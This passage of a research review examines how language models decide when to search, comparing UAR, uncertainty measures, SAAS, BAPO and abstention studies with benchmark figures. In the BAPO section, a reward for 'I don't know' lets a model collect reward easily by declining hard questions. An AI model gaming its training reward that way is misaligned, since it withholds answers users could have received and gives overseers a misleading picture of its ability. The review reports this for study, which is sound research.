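UAR's own tests compare it with only three other methods. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compares 35 methods, but not UAR. Eight are recent retrieval systems and 27 are general measures of a model's uncertainty. For example, mean entropy averages how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and lexical similarity samples several answers and checks how much their wording overlaps. A small classifier turns the measure into a decision about whether to search. The paper tests them all with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each of six datasets.

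On Natural Questions, lexical similarity reached 51.2% accuracy with an average of 1.6 calls to the language model and 0.58 searches per question. DRAGIN, which detects uncertain tokens as the model generates text, scored 48.0% with 4.5 calls and 2.24 searches. One version of Rowen, which checks whether answers agree across languages and models, scored 49.4% with 55 calls.

The uncertainty methods compare less favourably with the complex systems on questions that combine several facts. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the two as comparable there, but on 2WikiMultihopQA the best uncertainty method scored 38.4% against DRAGIN's 45.6%. The uncertainty methods search at most once, while DRAGIN can search again after finding the first fact. UAR also searches at most once, and Cheng and colleagues did not test it on such questions.

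A method could produce good answers without accurately predicting whether the model could answer alone. DRAGIN's predictions were close to chance, even on datasets where its final answers were among the best. SeaKR, which like UAR uses the model's internal state, had an AUROC of 0.78 on TriviaQA but only 0.37 on 2WikiMultihopQA, worse than chance.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also trained the uncertainty classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another. Final-answer accuracy usually fell by less than 4%. Self-knowledge fell more and never improved, and the classifiers tended to trigger searches more often than before. UAR's self-knowledge classifier was trained only on TriviaQA, so its good result on WebQuestions is encouraging, but this is only one transfer, and both datasets consist of short factual questions.

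Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, left the language model out of the decision to retrieve. They used 27 features, most of them drawn from the question and reference data, such as page views for the Wikipedia articles on the people and places the question mentions. On the same six datasets, at least one group of features roughly matched the uncertainty measures, without any extra calls to the model.

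Much of this success may come from learning whether to retrieve by default on each dataset. The classifier based on page views retrieved for 92% of the questions in Natural Questions and scored 49.8%, compared with 49.6% for always retrieving. On TriviaQA, it retrieved for 15% of questions and scored 63.2%, compared with 63.6% for never retrieving. Choosing the better default for each dataset would have done about as well, as it did in UAR's test.

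### Not knowing the answer and benefiting from a search

Marina and colleagues also report the score of an ideal system that searches exactly when the model's own answer is wrong. Subtracting the "never" score from this ideal score gives the share of questions the model gets right only with retrieval, and subtracting the "always" score gives the share it gets right only without retrieval.

| With Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
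|---|---|---|---|
| Right with or without retrieval | 33.4% | 51.0% | 23.6% |
| Right only without retrieval | 11.2% | 12.6% | 5.0% |
| Right only with retrieval | 16.2% | 10.0% | 17.4% |
| Wrong with or without retrieval | 39.2% | 26.4% | 54.0% |

Even an ideal system, which searches exactly when the model would otherwise answer wrongly, would therefore make many useless searches. On Natural Questions, it searches for 55.4% of questions and still gets 39.2% of all questions wrong. On each of the three datasets, more than 70% of its searches fail to produce a correct answer. These searches take time but don't reduce accuracy.

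Searching when the model already knows the answer is riskier. On Natural Questions, retrieval made a quarter of the model's correct answers wrong. UAR's strict ten-out-of-ten labels make such searches more likely. The harm depends on the search system. In this comparison, constant retrieval lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 63.6% to 61.0%, while in UAR's test it raised accuracy by more than 6 points.

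Dado and colleagues tried to predict how much retrieval would improve an answer. Predictors that use only statistics of the question, such as how rare its words are, had correlations of about 0 to 0.1 with the actual gain. None of these used a model's hidden state, so the result doesn't show that a classifier like UAR's would fail. Their own predictor, Internal Prober, does use hidden states. It processes the question with and without the retrieved passages, estimates the quality of each answer and computes the gain from the two estimates. Its correlation with the actual gain ranged from 0.35 to 0.61.

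They then used retrieval only when the predicted gain was positive. With Falcon3-10B, a keyword search, and GPT-4o scoring the answers, the average score on TriviaQA rose from 0.764 when always retrieving to about 0.78. Always picking the better of the two answers, with or without retrieval, would have given 0.821. On HotpotQA the improvement was at most 0.005. The benefit was generally smaller with a better search system, and in a few cases selective retrieval did slightly worse than always retrieving.

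Internal Prober needs the retrieved passages to make its prediction, so it can protect the model from bad passages but can't avoid the search. UAR decides before the search, and *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey of the field, groups it with other methods that do so. Deciding earlier saves time, but UAR has no information about what the search would find. It makes the same decision on a question about an obscure person whether or not the document collection contains the answer.

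Protection from bad passages may also matter less for stronger models. In *Rethinking the Necessity of Adaptive Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2026) always retrieved passages, then used a ranking model to discard the irrelevant ones, or all of them if none was useful. With Alpaca-7B, an early and weak model, filtering raised the average score on three datasets from 18.01 with ten unfiltered passages to 20.15. With Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, filtering lowered the score from 34.18 to 32.75. Feng and colleagues conclude that filtering mainly saves computation for stronger models.

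## What happens when models run their own searches

UAR decides once, before the model gives a short answer, whether to retrieve information. Cheng and colleagues list this among its limitations and leave repeated retrieval during longer responses to future work. A search agent writes its own queries as it reasons. After reading each set of results, it decides whether to search again or answer, so it makes UAR's decision many times in one task.

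Self-knowledge is harder to measure in this setting. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that almost all existing methods were designed for single questions. When they tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence was not consistently more reliable than a baseline that used only the step number.

### How commercial assistants decide

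According to Anthropic's developer page *Web search tool*, Claude decides when to search based on the prompt, whereas UAR leaves that decision to separate classifiers. Anthropic says that a simple factual check usually takes one to three searches, that a comparison may take ten or more, and that developers can cap the number. The instructions behind Claude's chat apps probably add little, because the version in Anthropic's *System prompts* comes from chats with web search turned off.

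Outsiders therefore have to infer the criteria from the models' behaviour. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave five commercial models 200 questions on widely known facts and 200 on news from two days in November 2025, after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90–92% of the news questions and only 1% of the others. Part of this difference came from the questions' wording. The two models searched for 98–99% of the news questions that contained a cue such as a year or "recent", and 77–82% of those that didn't.

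Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions. On 90 of the 152 where it did not search, it chose the option "not enough information", although its search tool could have supplied it. When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39. The search records for the other two models were too unreliable to interpret.

### More answers, fewer admissions of ignorance

Developers usually train search agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. If only a correct final answer earns a reward, an unnecessary search doesn't lower the reward, and "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong guess.

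In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) measured how a search tool affects both answering and abstaining. They assembled 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions ask for something nobody can know, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Some rest on a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay. Others omit essential information, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. A model could abstain by saying "I don't know", pointing out the problem or asking for clarification.

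In a test of nine models with and without search, search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the rate at which models correctly declined to answer unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. It also doubled the computation used per correct response. The models were GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Kimi-K2, two versions of Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Small-24B and Hermes3-3B.

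Hermes3-3B, a small model, accounts for much of the fall in abstention, dropping from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models fell only from about 52.7% to 50.2% on average, and Kimi-K2 improved slightly. (The nine scores without search average 53.6%, a little below the reported 54.7%.) For most of these models, search added many correct answers and reduced abstention only slightly.

The retrieved documents help explain this drawback. Few documents state that something is unknown or that a question makes no sense, and only 13–22% of the passages retrieved for unanswerable questions gave any such indication. The six models in this analysis abstained correctly about 90% of the time or more when all the relevant evidence indicated that a question was unanswerable, but less than 20% of the time when all of it appeared to support an answer. Instructions with examples of good abstention raised their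 average rate of correct abstention from 50.2% to 63.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 2 points.

Newer models have the same difficulty with harder questions. For a separate study, *HopRefusalBench*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 889 unanswerable questions that require two to five steps of reasoning. A refusal counted as correct only if the model identified the flaw in the question. The models could search up to eight times. Their extended reasoning modes were off, and they were not told they could decline to answer. Nine of the ten models gave fewer correct refusals with search than without it. The table shows four of them.

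| Model | Correct refusals without search | Correct refusals with search | Answers to the flawed question without search | Answers to the flawed question with search | Searches ran out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% | 25.2% | 68.8% | 72.7% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6% | 26.8% | 47.4% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4% | 42.9% | 52.9% | 50.6% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.6% | 17.0% | 64.2% | 35.1% | 47.0% |

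With search, eight of the ten models answered a smaller share of the flawed questions, so the fall in correct refusals does not mean that search made these models invent more answers. Many attempts used up all eight searches without producing a response, and the researchers did not ask for one afterwards. If they had, the models might have refused or invented an answer, so the results depend partly on the search limit.

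### Teaching a model which searches it needs

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, tracked a search agent trained with a reward only for correct answers. By step 50, the share of attempts without a search had dropped to nearly zero. The share of searches made after the agent already had enough evidence kept rising and approached 50%. Adding a fixed penalty for every search did not solve the problem, because the model also stopped making searches it needed, and training collapsed at around step 250.

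SAAS charges only for searches that appear wasted. For each training question, the current model makes one group of attempts with search disabled and another with search enabled. The number of correct answers in each group determines the label:

| Label | Condition | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Search not needed | At least two correct attempts without search | A fixed amount for every search |
| Search needed | No correct attempt without search, at least one with it | The same amount for each search beyond the fewest used in any correct attempt |
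| Undetermined | Any other result | None |

The penalty applies only to attempts with a fully correct answer, so the model cannot gain by skipping a search and guessing wrong. The model first trains with the answer reward alone, and the penalties start once its validation score stops improving. When Tang and colleagues trained a 3B model with the penalties from the beginning, its average accuracy was 40.9% instead of 45.8%.

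Across seven question sets, the 7B version of SAAS reached 48.7% accuracy with an average of 0.97 searches per question. HiPRAG, a rival method that rewards or penalises individual search steps, reached 49.8% with 2.19 searches. HiPRAG's overall lead comes from Natural Questions, where it was 8.2 points ahead, since the differences on the other six sets roughly cancel out. SAAS still searched on 45.9% of the questions that the model could answer unaided, while HiPRAG searched on all of them.

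SAAS and UAR both label questions by sampling repeated answers, but SAAS needs only two correct answers to label a search unnecessary, while UAR needs ten out of ten. Like SKR, SAAS also tests whether searching helps, and it recalculates the labels as the model learns. In one training run, the share of questions the model could answer without search rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. When Tang and colleagues fixed the labels before training, the 3B model's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 42.8%. UAR's labels don't go out of date in this way because its language model stays frozen.

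### Rewarding "I don't know" without encouraging it too early

SAAS teaches a model when to stop searching, but it rewards a final "I don't know" no more than a wrong answer. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examined how this kind of training affects a model's awareness of its limits by comparing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version that other researchers had trained to search by rewarding correct answers. Both had instructions to say "I don't know" if they could not solve a question. The trained version was more accurate (51.25% compared with 41.25%) but said "I don't know" only 3.65% of the time, compared with 18.75% for the original. A more capable model should decline less often, but among the questions each model answered, the share of correct answers rose only from 50.76% to 53.24%, so the trained version was answering many questions it should have declined. The test had only 80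 questions.

As a remedy, BAPO has the model attempt each question eight times with search available. If no attempt is correct, each one that ended in "I don't know" earns a reward of 0.5, compared with 1 for a fully correct answer. On its own, this rule let the model collect rewards easily without trying hard questions. Liu and colleagues therefore withhold the bonus early in training unless "I don't know" responses fall below 5%. Once accuracy levels off, they apply it except on questions where the eight attempts give at least four different answers, which they take as a sign that the model is still exploring. Without these two restrictions, a 3B model declined 35.2% of questions instead of 16.8%, and its accuracy was 37.8% instead of 44.8%.

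At 7B, BAPO averaged 50.5% accuracy over four sets of multi-step questions, compared with 51.7% for the same training without the bonus. BAPO got about 58% of the questions it chose to answer right, while the comparison model answered every question. The comparison model also failed about 77% of the questions BAPO declined, judged over five attempts, so BAPO could probably have answered the other 23% correctly.

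BAPO is far quicker than Cheng's refusal experiment to treat a question as one the model can answer, since it withholds the reward for refusing if even one of eight answers is correct. BAPO also tests the model with a search tool, so a refusal means that looking the answer up didn't help either.

### When the search finds nothing

UAR has no equivalent of that refusal. When its classifiers trigger a search, UAR puts the passages in a prompt that asks for the answer and states that the model can refer to the relevant ones. The model may still decline to answer, but no part of UAR checks whether the search succeeded or offers "I don't know" as an option.

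Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what agents do when a search fails. For 557 questions, they removed every passage containing the answer from a collection of 21 million passages. The search tool still returned its closest matches, as ordinary search tools do. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined to answer at most 2.3% of these questions. They answered 28–42% of questions correctly from memory, depending on the model and dataset.

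The researchers then had the tool return a message that it had found no reliable results. Average abstention rose from 23% to 97% for two Qwen3 models and from 28% to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 1.4% to 3.2% for Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. A general instruction to answer "unknown" when they lacked supporting evidence worked better on those two, raising abstention to 17.3%. But with Opus 5.5 on Natural Questions, correct answers fell from 41.6% to 22.2%, while wrong or hedged ones fell only from 52.9% to 50.6%, so nearly all the new abstentions replaced correct answers. A self-knowledge classifier like UAR's might help identify which answers from memory to keep, though Chandradevan and colleagues did not try one.

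A real search tool would also have to detect its own failures. A simple detector, tuned to raise a false alarm on no more than 5% of answerable questions, caught only 16% of the failures on Natural Questions and 37% on HotpotQA.

Abstention also depends on what came earlier in the conversation. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a confident earlier answer from the assistant lowered abstention by 31.9 points for Gemma when the evidence was neutral. A user who insisted on a claim raised abstention by 41.3 points for gpt-oss. But that user also asked for confirmation, so some of those abstentions may only mean that the model could not confirm the claim.

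Retrieving is therefore no substitute for abstaining, but a model that only refuses leaves many questions unanswered that a search would settle. On TriviaQA, Llama2-7B-chat got 69% of questions right with UAR and 39% after DPO refusal training. The refusal-trained model answered at most 22% of questions wrongly, while UAR failed to produce the right answer on 31%, so UAR probably gave more wrong answers as well as more correct ones.

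A search agent can both look things up and decline to answer. On the news questions from Pathirage and Srijomkwan, GPT-5 mini without search got 37% right and chose "not enough information" half the time. With search, it got 83% right and still chose that option for 14%, though some of those questions had faulty answer keys or referred to an unnamed article.
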